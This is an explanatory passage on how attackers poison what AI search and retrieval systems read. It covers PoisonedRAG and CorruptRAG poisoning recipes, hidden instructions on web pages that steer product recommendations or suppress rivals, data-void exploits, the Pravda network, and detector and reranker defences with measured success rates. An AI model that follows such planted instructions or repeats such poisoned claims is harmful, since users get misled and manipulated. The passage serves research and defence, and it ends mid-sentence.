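Russinovich studied attacks in which the model performs the action the user wanted but fills in a detail chosen by the attacker. Probes on the planted text could not predict which of these attacks would succeed, scoring 0.527 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored between 0.82 and 0.90 once the model was writing the altered detail. Before writing it, the model had typically quoted the planted sentence in its reasoning and then adopted it. A false price in an otherwise normal answer is a similar error, although Russinovich tested only the details that models pass to tools.

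The hidden text in Howard's quiz experiment of November 2026 was even less of an attack. It was a sixth problem, which was to solve t² − 11t + 24 = 0 and show all steps. The text contained no mention of AI and no claim about its source. Claude and Codex both gave the correct answers, 3 and 8. Codex solved the problem after writing on its answer sheet that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as content, not instructions.

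A better sense of who was speaking would not have helped the assistants here, because Howard had asked for a complete answer sheet, which made the questions in the file the task, and the hidden question had the same tags as the other five. The case also does not fit neatly under Liu and colleagues' definition, because the assistants completed the injected task in addition to the target task, not instead of it.

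Russinovich puts requests such as "follow the instructions in the document" in a separate category, delegated authority. His defence does not try to block them because obeying may be what the user wants. Howard's request was of this kind, but it covered a quiz with five questions and an optional challenge, and the file contained an extra item. Both assistants noticed and reported the mismatch. A teacher who read their notes could delete the extra answer, so it is debatable whether the assistants did anything wrong. But if an assistant passes its work straight to another program, there may be no one to read the note.

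## How a planted page gets retrieved

Howard gave his quiz to the assistants himself, but an attacker on the open web can't do that. The attacker's page has no effect unless the system retrieves it from a huge collection in response to someone else's question. Many studies of planted text skipped this step and put the text directly into the model's context, so their success rates apply only to pages that have already been retrieved.

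### Keyword and embedding search

A keyword retriever scores a page by the words it shares with the question. The standard formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight, gives each repeat of a word less credit, and marks down long pages. A word's weight is roughly ln(N/n), where N is the number of pages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose someone asks how long the battery lasts in the Velo 3, an invented camera. In a collection of a million pages, "Velo" might appear on 10 and "battery" on 20,000, which gives them weights of 11.5 and 3.9. A page that names the camera therefore has a large advantage.

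An embedding retriever, also called a dense retriever, compares meanings. A small model turns the question and each text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It can match the question to a review that says the camera "dies after an hour", even if the review never mentions a battery. The score is usually the sum of the products of matching numbers:

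S(Q, T) = q₁t₁ + q₂t₂ + … + qₙtₙ

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. Suppose there are only three, which measure how much a text is about this camera, about battery life and about anything else. The question's embedding is (0.6, 0.8, 0).

| Text | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Planted page about the camera's battery | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.96 = 0.94 |
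| Page from the camera's manual | (0.60, 0.64, 0.48) | 0.36 + 0.51 = 0.87 |
| Honest review, mostly about picture quality | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.58 + 0.22 = 0.80 |
| Guide to phone batteries | (0, 0.80, 0.60) | 0 + 0.64 = 0.64 |

The score doesn't depend on whether a text is true. If the system passes the two highest-scoring texts to the model, the model gets the manual and the planted page but not the honest review, which complains about the battery. The planted page adds a false claim and pushes out the text that contradicted it.

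In general, a system that retrieves k texts will include a single planted page if it scores higher than the k-th best legitimate text. The attacker can raise the page's score or choose a question on which the legitimate texts score badly.

### PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes a form of knowledge poisoning, which means adding false documents to the collection from which a system retrieves. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, such as "Tim Cook" for the question of who runs OpenAI, then adds a few texts designed both to be retrieved and to make the model give that answer. An earlier attack planted strings of random characters that a retriever would return for all sorts of questions, but those strings could not make the model give a chosen answer. Later researchers have refined the *PoisonedRAG* method and used it for comparison.

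Let D be the database, Γ the set of planted texts, and E(Q; D ∪ Γ) the k texts that the retriever returns for a question Q from the two combined. For M questions Q₁ to Q_M with chosen wrong answers R₁ to R_M, the attacker wants the Γ that gives

max (1/M) Σᵢ 𝟙[LLM(Qᵢ; E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ)) = Rᵢ]

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the expression is the attack success rate. The attacker can't maximize this rate directly, because he can't read the database or query the model. Zou and colleagues replaced the problem with two conditions that each planted text should meet. The retrieval condition is that the text ranks among the top k for the question. The generation condition is that a model given only this text would produce the wrong answer.

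A planted text must resemble the question closely enough to be retrieved, and it must also supply the attacker's answer. These conditions can conflict, because a copy of the question is the closest match but contains no answer. Each planted text therefore has two parts, one for each condition. In the black-box version of the attack, where the attacker knows nothing about the retriever, the first part is the question itself and the second is a short false passage written by GPT-4.

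To test whether both parts were needed, they compared this attack with others on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions paired with 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia. For each question, they planted five texts and the system retrieved five texts.

| Planted text | Share of the five retrieved places it took | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| A string optimised only to affect the model | 0% | 2% |
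| A command to give the wrong answer, containing the question | 73% | 62% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question and the false passage | 96% | 97% |

A text that met only one condition almost always failed. The false passage alone did fairly well, though, because it was on the right subject and the retriever often returned it. On another question set, HotpotQA, the passage alone filled 99% of the retrieval slots and succeeded every time.

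The size of the database matters less than it seems to, although the 97% figure is often quoted with it, as five texts among 2.68 million. Nearly all of those passages are about other subjects and never compete for the five places. The attack still succeeded 95% of the time when the researchers used 21 million Wikipedia passages instead.

It matters more that the researchers wrote directly into the database and knew the exact wording of each question. A real attacker would have to get an edit past Wikipedia's editors or get a website indexed. When the researchers had GPT-4 rephrase the questions, success fell only to 87%, so the attacker didn't need the exact wording but still had to know what people would ask.

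The number of planted texts also favored the attacker. Five were planted and the system retrieved five, so the model saw almost nothing except the attacker's material. The attack succeeded less often when the system retrieved more than five texts, because the rest were genuine passages. The test covered 100 questions with short factual answers. The main model was Google's PaLM 2, from 2023, which answered only 70% of them correctly without an attack. The attack succeeded 97% of the time against both PaLM 2 and GPT-4. Under attack, an agent that wrote its own searches gave the wrong answer 72% of the time.

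### Surviving the later stages

The basic PoisonedRAG system sent whatever it retrieved straight to the model. Many current systems first run the retrieved texts through a reranker, a slower and more accurate program that reorders them and passes on only the best. Attacks on shopping assistants had often skipped the retriever as well. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested such attacks on a complete system with a retriever, a reranker and a generator (the model that writes the answer).

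They tracked each altered document with three indicators, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- Retrieval survival, S_r: the retriever puts the document in its top ten.
- Reranking exposure, E_ρ: the reranker puts it in the top five, which the generator reads.
- Generation success, S_g: the generator names the product among its three recommendations.

Each requires the one before, since the generator picks from the listings it receives and the reranker can promote only what the retriever has found:

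S_g = 1 ⇒ E_ρ = 1 ⇒ S_r = 1

The final success rate is therefore the product of three shares. In one of the tests, 50.5% of altered documents passed the retrieval stage, 31% of the retrieved documents reached the generator's top five, and the generator recommended 77% of those, for an overall success rate of 12%.

The researchers used Amazon's ESCI data, which pairs shopping queries with products that people have rated for relevance. They drew 200 queries for BM25 and 200 for an embedding retriever, and used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as both reranker and generator. For each query, they altered a product that had ranked sixth or tenth, rebuilt the index and ran the whole system again.

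The researchers tried seven attacks. One added a fixed override command to the product's description. In three others, a language model rewrote the added text over several rounds. Two of these, CORE-review and CORE-reason, produced text resembling a customer's review or a buying guide, while the third, TAP, produced appeals addressed to the recommender. The last three were gradient-based, using the model's parameters to search for strings of tokens that would change its output.

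The table shows results for products that started in tenth place, averaged over the two retrievers. The first column of figures comes from a separate test in which the generator received all ten listings directly, with the altered one last.

| Attack | Recommended, generator only | Survived retrieval | Reached the top five | Recommended, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override command | 11.0% | 59.3% | 20.5% | 14.8% |
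| CORE-review | 30.2% | 92.3% | 61.3% | 46.8% |
| CORE-reason | 30.5% | 94.8% | 67.5% | 53.5% |
| TAP | 77.5% | 88.3% | 43.0% | 40.3% |
| Gradient-based (average of three) | 1.5% | 74.9% | 3.7% | 1.3% |

About a fifth of all the altered documents were no longer retrieved. Those with the override command were dropped most often because the command contained nothing about the product or the query. BM25 lowers a page's score for the extra length, and the page's embedding shifts towards the new subject. In the camera example, adding a long command to the planted page might move its embedding from (0.28, 0.96, 0) to (0.22, 0.77, 0.60). Its score would fall from 0.94 to 0.75, below the honest review's score, and the system would no longer retrieve it. When retrieval was guaranteed, however, the command was effective, and the system recommended the product 43.5% of the time.

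CORE-reason did about four percentage points better with real retrieval than with guaranteed retrieval, because its buying guides repeated the customer's query. None of the other three stronger attacks did better with real retrieval.

Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier studies, which reported success rates as high as about 80%, greatly overstated the danger. This is true of TAP, whose success rate fell from 77.5% with the generator alone to 40.3% in the full system, where the two CORE attacks did better. Across all seven attacks, the average success rate was 21.9% with the generator alone and 22.7% in the full system, so the added stages changed which attacks worked but gave no overall protection.

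The figures also make it doubtful that retrieval and reranking defeated the gradient-based attacks. These attacks averaged below 2% in the full system, but they did hardly better against the generator alone, even though the researchers had optimised them against the same model. For products that started in sixth place, they averaged 3.5% in the full system.

### When a reranker helps the attacker

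The reranker in this study often made the attack more successful. With retrieval guaranteed, adding it raised the success rate by 16.5 percentage points on average, and passing on only its top five results reduced that gain by 4.6 points. A reranker built from a general language model also processes the planted text, so an appeal that would influence the generator can influence the reranker first. Position probably contributed too, because this reranker favoured altered listings near the end of its input, where a product in tenth place sits, while the generator favoured those near the start.

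A different kind of reranker gave better protection. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, used small models that they had trained only to judge relevance, on ordinary documents with no attacks among them. On Natural Questions, one of these rerankers cut PoisonedRAG's success from 72.6% to 34.8%, and cut a planted command's success from 67.2% to 2.4%. (The 72.6% is lower than the original 97% partly because the researchers used another model and 500 questions.)

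Some of this protection arose because Yang and colleagues added the question to every candidate text before reranking, so a planted text gained nothing by repeating it. Better-written false passages still succeeded 63% of the time against the same reranker, even though the attacker didn't know its parameters. A relevance model can reject a text that reads as if a question had been tacked on, but a fluent, focused passage that answers the question wrongly is still relevant.

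### How easy the surviving attacks are to detect

Yin and colleagues also tested classifiers that flag suspicious text, scoring them by F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Meta's Prompt Guard, a ready-made classifier, scored 95.6% on the override command but close to zero on all three attacks written by a language model. Two other ready-made classifiers also missed nearly all the CORE texts. After further training on altered and clean listings from 104 queries, Prompt Guard averaged 96.9% across the seven attacks.

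That result came from a test in which half the listings were altered. With one altered listing for every nine clean ones, F1 fell to 81.2%, and about 29% of the alarms were false. If only one listing in a thousand were altered and the error rates stayed the same, well over 90% of the alarms would be false. The classifier had also trained on the same seven attacks used in the test, so an attacker who wrote in another style might escape detection.

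### Ranking on the open web

The shopping study altered only products that already ranked in the top ten, so it measured whether an attacker could stay there and didn't test whether an unknown page could get in. The system also judged products only by their titles and descriptions, while a real shop can use sales figures and customer ratings, which a seller can't change by editing his own text. Results from simpler benchmarks often did not hold in *SAGEO Arena* (2026), a test environment with a full search system and a large collection of pages.

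Web search engines also use signals from outside the page, including links between pages and what other users search for and click on (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018, *Data Voids*). An attacker controls every word on his site but has much less control over who links to it. He must also get the search engine to index his page, a step the database experiments left out. PoisonedRAG's 97% is therefore a poor guide to what a new website could achieve on a popular subject.

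An attacker can avoid most of the competition by choosing a question that few reliable pages answer. Golebiewski and boyd called such gaps data voids. Their example was Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Bing and Google returned tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page was mostly automatically generated listings, such as weather and property pages. Golebiewski and boyd judged that anyone could get onto that page fairly easily with new content and a little search optimisation. A retriever still returns k texts when few good ones exist, so the k-th best honest text may be only loosely related to the question and easy to outrank.

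Voids can also open suddenly. Few people had searched for Sutherland Springs, Texas, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people using Twitter and Reddit had pushed a false claim linking the gunman to the left-wing movement Antifa onto the first page of search results. An attacker can also create a void by inventing a term, publishing many pages about it and encouraging people to search for it.

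### A live test of data voids

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested this on the real web in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They made up 56 harmless stories, such as an explanation of why small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are painted red, and published one page about each. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about the stories in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. They counted an answer as a success if it used, cited or listed the planted page.

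This happened in 31% of the 504 answers, but the rate depended heavily on where the page was:

| Host | Pages | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A domain over six years old, with links from other sites | 20 | 56% |
| New domains, with pages submitted to Google by hand | 21 | 29% |
| New domains, with nothing submitted | 15 | 0% |

A planted page had no effect when the researchers left search engines to find it, even though it had almost no competition. The benefit of an established domain varied by product. Gemini's rate was 78% for the old domain and 14% for the new domains with submitted pages, while ChatGPT's rates were 38% and 43%. Each group had about 20 pages, so the small difference for ChatGPT may be due to chance.

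Guerra and colleagues tried several types of void, and false claims attached to a recent event did best while conspiracy theories did worst. The researchers suggest that recency helped the claims about recent events and that the loaded questions used for conspiracy theories may have triggered the models' safeguards. Features meant to make AI systems cite a page, such as statistics and an early summary, had no detectable effect. Only ten pages lacked these features, so the study could rule out a doubling of the odds but not a smaller benefit.

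The 31% includes answers that cited the page with a warning and a few that only listed it, so it is not a rate of deception. The assistants used or cited the planted content without a warning in 109 answers, or 22%. The questions also contained terms from the story, as if the user had already heard about it. The researchers tested no well-covered subjects, so their results show that one page can shape answers when little or nothing else covers a subject, but not how much harder that would be when other coverage exists.

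## False claims published for AI systems to repeat

A page containing false claims can change an assistant's answer without including any instructions. The assistant finds the page, treats it as evidence and reports what it says, which is roughly what the user asked for. Pranksters, businesses and governments all publish such pages. Researchers disagree about how often assistants repeat the claims, partly because they have asked very different questions.

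### The hot-dog championship

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website called "The best tech journalists at eating hot dogs". Lily Ray, a specialist in search optimisation, had told him that one blog post could change what AI tools tell people. Germain wrote that competitive hot-dog eating was popular among technology reporters, and ranked them by their results at the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which does not exist. He put himself first, followed by some invented reporters and some real ones who had given permission.

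Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews (the AI answers at the top of Google Search) were repeating Germain's ranking, according to a BBC article quoted in Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it. The other systems sometimes noted that the page might be a joke, so Germain added a line saying it was not satire. For a while after that, they seemed to treat the page as more serious.

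This was a demonstration on one question rather than a measurement, and it doesn't show why Claude differed. Claude may have judged the page unreliable, or its search tool may not have returned the page.

The subject was a data void, meaning that no other page covered it. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* pointed out that Google's record of searches for it was a flat line. With nothing to compare the claim with, a model can doubt it only if the claim is implausible or the source looks unreliable. Visitors to Germain's website could see that the author had ranked himself first, a good clue that the page was unreliable. Someone who read only the AI answer could easily miss this.

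Germain also published a page about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping, giving them invented names and departments. In Scientific American's podcast interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the host searched for the subject, and Google's AI Overview described two of the imaginary officers, including one who supposedly directed traffic while keeping three hoops spinning.

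A rival page by Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider put her first at a later contest in Paris, but the AI system still named Germain as champion. He thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and several blog posts had by then repeated his claim, although the BBC article explained that it was false. If he is right, debunking a false claim can make AI systems more likely to repeat it. The correction can also reach their answers, however. On 25 February a reader of Schneier's blog posted an answer from Grok that still called Germain the reigning champion, but went on to explain that he had made the whole thing up to test AI systems.

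### Weighing sources that disagree

A search on most subjects returns several pages, some of which conflict. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein collected real web pages that gave opposite answers to contested questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, and examined which features led a model to adopt a page's answer. The models, now several generations old, relied heavily on a page's relevance to the question. Features that matter to people, such as scientific references and a neutral tone, had little effect.

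*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents CorruptRAG, an attack that plants one text per question. The original test of PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack, used five, enough to crowd out nearly all the true texts. With only one planted text, and with GPT-4o-mini as the generator, PoisonedRAG succeeded 69% of the time on Natural Questions, while CorruptRAG succeeded 97% of the time.

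Like a PoisonedRAG text, a CorruptRAG text begins with the question. It then gives the correct answer but calls it outdated, and says that recent data supports the attacker's answer. The attacker therefore needs to know the correct answer, but can usually get it by asking the system. In a second version, a language model rewrites the text as a short, natural passage meant to affect related questions too. Across three sets of questions and four models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the two versions succeeded between 84% and 98% of the time.

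The honest texts give the right answer without mentioning the planted answer, while the planted text gives a reason why the others contradict it. Preferring newer information is generally a good rule, for example for prices or for who holds an office, and CorruptRAG exploits it. Outnumbering the planted text does little to stop the attack. CorruptRAG's success rate stayed about the same when the system retrieved 30 texts instead of five. When Zhang and colleagues added extra texts with the correct answer, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's fell only from 97% to 80%.

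Defences designed for hidden commands did even worse. Warning the model about instructions in the retrieved text cut the success rate of a planted command from 78% to 63% and left CorruptRAG's at 94%. A language model that screened texts for attacks caught 95% of the commands but only 10% of the CorruptRAG texts, and in the CorruptRAG test it also wrongly flagged a fifth of the clean texts.

Zhang and colleagues put their texts directly into the database and tested models that companies have since replaced. A live search result also comes with a web address and often a date, which a model could use to check a text's claim to be the latest news.

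Current assistants sometimes examine where a claim comes from. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 test that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. When asked how many people had signed a petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data.

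Meta AI did less well on a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The story came from a fake Le Point video spread by pro-Russian websites and Russian state media. Meta AI said it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

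NPR also found that Claude's answers cited state-aligned sources more often when Claude failed to debunk a claim than when it succeeded. The sources may have misled Claude, or there may have been few good sources on those claims. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

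A user's wording can also make chatbots less accurate. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested several chatbots in February 2026 and found that accuracy fell sharply on questions that assumed something false. The test included only 100 such questions per model, all in English and based on four days of news, and the paper presents the result as suggestive.

### The Pravda network

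The Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, is a group of about 150 websites and the largest known attempt to fill the web with one side's claims. It is separate from the Pravda.ru sites and the old Communist Party newspaper. The network started in April 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified it in February 2024 and traced its administration to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, translated into dozens of languages.

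In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published about 3.6 million articles a year. Hardly anyone seemed to read them. The network's Telegram channels had 43 followers on average, and one of its English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month. The group concluded that the articles were probably meant for AI systems, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". The argument is that the more pro-Russian text there is on the web, the more of it will end up in language models.

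The idea that the Pravda network targets AI systems is inferred from its lack of readers, which could have other explanations. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Some evidence suggests that Russian propagandists had AI in mind. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan is known for his own fake local news sites, so his remark is weak evidence of what the Pravda network's owners intend.

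In March 2025 NewsGuard published an audit under the title *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Its analysts took 15 false claims that the network had spread and put each to ten chatbots in three ways:

- as a neutral question
- as a leading question that assumed the claim was true
- as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation, in some cases with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards

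Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the false claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda stories containing false claims.

Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, had never been available in Ukraine, and President Zelensky had not banned it. When NewsGuard asked why he had banned it, six of the ten chatbots gave reasons for a ban.

### Why the measured rates differ

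On 22 April 2025, less than seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, Alyukov and colleagues ran a test that produced a much lower figure than NewsGuard's. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city, and got 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) linked to a Pravda site, and four of those used the link to support the false claim.

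They criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full list of prompts, using obscure questions and counting answers that included a warning as repetitions of the claim. The table shows these two tests alongside two from 2026.

| Test | Questions | Chatbots | What counted as failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 claims from the Pravda network, each asked neutrally, in a leading way and with the aim of getting misinformation | 10 | Repeating the claim, with or without a caveat | 33.6% |
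| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 neutral yes-or-no questions, five based on NewsGuard's | 4 | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 10 false claims in the news, not only Russian ones | 11 | Repeating the claim | Over 28% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 15 claims spread by Russia, China or Iran, each asked neutrally and in a leading way | 6 | Anything short of a full debunking | About 25% |

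The January 2026 figure comes from NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

Much of the gap between the two 2025 tests comes from the prompts. A third of NewsGuard's prompts were attempts to make the chatbot produce misinformation, which test its safeguards but show little about the answers it gives someone who wants the truth. Walter and Muros (2025), in *How do I spot errors in AI chatbots?*, reported that neutral and leading questions produced a wrong answer in around 16% of cases, a figure NewsGuard had not published. If that is a share of all the answers in the audit and not just of the answers to those questions, the rate for ordinary users was about 24%, still well below a third.

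A single word in a question can also matter. NewsGuard asked why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, while Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had and requested a yes-or-no answer.

Counting answers that repeat a false claim with a disclaimer made less difference in NewsGuard's 2024 audit of a different Russian network. Of 570 answers, 152 repeated a false claim outright and 29 did so with a disclaimer, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows*. The repetition rate was 27% without the answers that carried disclaimers and 32% with them.

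Timing probably lowered the second figure too. All five claims that Alyukov and colleagues borrowed appear in NewsGuard's March report, so by April a search could turn up a page explaining that they were false. In an informal retest in November 2025, the Australian university UTS tried two of them on ChatGPT and Copilot, and both chatbots called the claims false and linked to fact-checkers (UTS, 2025). A test that uses old claims will therefore make chatbots look better than one that uses recent ones.

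Changes in how often chatbots decline to answer also distort comparisons over time. Cybersecurity Help's *AI chatbots now twice as likely to spread false claims* reports that in NewsGuard's general audits, the rate at which chatbots repeated false claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. But the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same period. Among the prompts they did answer, the rate rose from about 26% to 35%, so their performance worsened but the rate did not double. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the change to both web access and fewer refusals. The rate was just over 28% in January 2026, which suggests some improvement, although NewsGuard uses different claims each time.

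All these rates are for questions that researchers chose because a false claim existed. Google told NPR that such questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. NPR also compared the AI answers with ordinary search, which is more informative than the rates alone. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the false claim uncritically, and an AI answer as a failure if it did not challenge the claim at all. By this measure, the chatbots did better than the search engines, but the AI summaries above the search results did worse than the search engines. Google's summaries debunked the claims most of the time and Bing's mostly failed to, though Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions.

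### Whether data voids are a rival explanation

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids explain the Pravda links better than grooming does. Three of their questions were about well-known claims, such as that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the answers linked to a Pravda site. All 34 links appeared in answers to narrow questions, including one about 13 supposed Pentagon laboratories in Armenia. They argue that if grooming worked, the links would have appeared across all types of question.

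The evidence about links is good, but it doesn't explain most of the false answers. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, but it never linked to Pravda. Copilot gave most of the Pravda links and rarely supported the claims. Alyukov and colleagues thought it unlikely that the chatbots had made things up, because several gave false answers to the same questions, but they could not rule it out.

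The two explanations are also less opposed than they look. Riddle, an online publication about Russia, argues that the findings are compatible with NewsGuard's, since propaganda does best on subjects that get little other coverage. Alyukov and colleagues anticipate this argument, saying that a network aiming at data voids would concentrate on obscure subjects, whereas Pravda copies everything. But a network that copies everything can fill data voids without planning to, because some of its millions of articles will be the only ones on their subject.

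Users face little risk from the Pravda network when they ask broad questions about the Russia–Ukraine war, but the risk is higher when they ask detailed questions about something only its sites have covered. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found a similar pattern in the sources assistants cite. Most were highly credible, but around 130 of those cited on the war were disinformation sources, about three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda.

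### Live search and training data

Germain's page almost certainly reached the chatbots through live search, although Schneier's post about the hot dogs has "training data" in its title. Germain's claim appeared in answers within a day, and developers do not retrain their models that quickly.

The distinction between training and search also complicates the argument over Pravda. The American Sunlight Project was largely worried about training, but a link in an answer is evidence of search. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before the audit came out, so it must have found the article through search. When a chatbot repeats a false claim without a link, the claim could have come from either training or search. None of the audits in the table separates the two, so a low rate of Pravda links cannot show that the network has failed to get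 into training data.

A researcher could test whether a model learned a false claim in training or found it through search by asking the same questions with web search switched off. Dates also help, because a model whose training ended before a claim appeared could have learned of it only through search. NPR's false claims first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026.

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, provides some direct evidence about training. It found Pravda articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training data, and reported further signs that language models had absorbed some of them. DFRLab calls this early evidence. Developers filter what they take from the archive, so an article's presence there does not show that any particular model learned from it, or that it changed an answer.

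The best evidence that state media can influence a model through training comes from China. Waight, Yang and colleagues (*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Nature, 2026) searched a large open collection of training text for passages matching media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64% of the collection's Chinese-language documents. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

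To test how such text affects a model, the researchers further trained Llama-2-13b, an open model from 2023, on it. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers to Chinese-language questions about Chinese politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. This experiment can show cause and effect because the researchers controlled what the model learned. Commercial models fit the same pattern. In a blind comparison, human judges found the answer to a question in Chinese more favourable than the answer to the same question in English 75.3% of the time.

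The original audits of commercial models date from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the study's authors, has since repeated the work on current models. These models still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese than in English, and they completed distinctive phrases from state media far more often than the older models did.

This shows influence on a model's general attitude, but it doesn't prove that anyone can plant a chosen false fact. The Chinese state could also build on decades of control over its media, and its articles were not written for AI systems. The Pravda network's annual output is similar in size to the 3.1 million documents, but it is spread over dozens of languages, most of which also have a free press. The network might have more effect in a language with little other text online, but none of these studies tested that.

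The two routes call for different remedies. A company can block a website from its search results at once, but the claims may come back from another source. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and then began citing the network's posts on the Russian social network VK, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. A claim that a model learned in training stays until the developer changes the model. Models can also learn accurate text in training, and Wack and other researchers have found that including fact-checking articles in the training data may greatly improve a model's answers about false claims.

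## Steering product recommendations

When a question has one right answer, such as who runs OpenAI, an AI system can protect itself by comparing sources and going with the majority. This helps little when someone asks which camera to buy, because several answers may be reasonable and every maker's page recommends a different camera. A seller can get its camera recommended without making the assistant say anything false, and the buyer will probably never learn that another camera would have suited him better.

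Every seller has a reason to want AI systems to recommend its products, while few people care enough to plant a false answer about OpenAI's management. Microsoft found that some sellers already use links designed to add a favourable note to an assistant's memory.

### Promoting one camera and discrediting another

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) called these attacks preference manipulation. They tested the attacks on two AI search services, Perplexity and Microsoft's Bing Copilot, in early 2024. They published 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news stories, and hid instructions on some of them in tiny white text.

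Bing initially recommended both of two similar invented cameras every time. After the researchers added hidden instructions to one camera's page, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Bing had already been recommending it every time, so the gap came from recommending the other camera less often. In a test against real cameras from makers such as Nikon and Fujifilm, Bing recommended the invented camera 34.0% of the time without hidden instructions and 59.4% with them. It recommended the real cameras 57.9% of the time.

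The instructions could also work from a page other than the seller's own. Hidden text on one page could make Bing cite only an invented newspaper, the Nachmittag Post, whose stories were on other pages. This worked at most 25% of the time, but in 80% of the successful cases Bing's answer did not mention the page with the instructions. Similar text could make Bing leave the newspaper out. Ordinary search optimisation has no clear way to lower a competitor's ranking, according to Nestaas and colleagues, so such text gives sellers a new way to hurt each other.

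Nestaas and colleagues also report that some attacks worked without explicit instructions, but the examples they print are not good evidence for this because they include instructions. One greets Bing and praises a camera, but adds that Bing should recommend no other camera and should not mention the message. Another, written for a news plugin (a tool that a model can choose to call), accuses the makers of rival plugins of human trafficking and then tells the model to use only this one. Simply calling the plugin the best news source on the internet had little effect.

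In most of these tests, the researchers told the search service to look on their own website, which no ordinary shopper would do, so their pages did not have to compete with others to be retrieved. In one test that named no website, the researchers first added a footnote to their laboratory's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, saying that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. They then asked Perplexity about the laboratory. When Perplexity ran on GPT-4o and read the GitHub page, it repeated the claim in all eight trials and never cited the laboratory's real website.

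### A prisoner's dilemma among sellers

Nestaas and colleagues found that sellers deciding whether to attack face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all would do better if none did. They had four listings compete and varied how many contained an attack. An honest seller could gain by attacking, no matter how many competitors already did, but as more sellers attacked, the search service recommended all of them less often. Claude 3 Opus, running in Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it found several attacks.

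Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, turned this into a mathematical model. Two sellers share a market worth 1 in each period. An attack costs c and succeeds with probability p. If both sellers' attacks succeed, the search results get worse, and the market keeps only a fraction β of its value. A seller's payoff is then one of the following:

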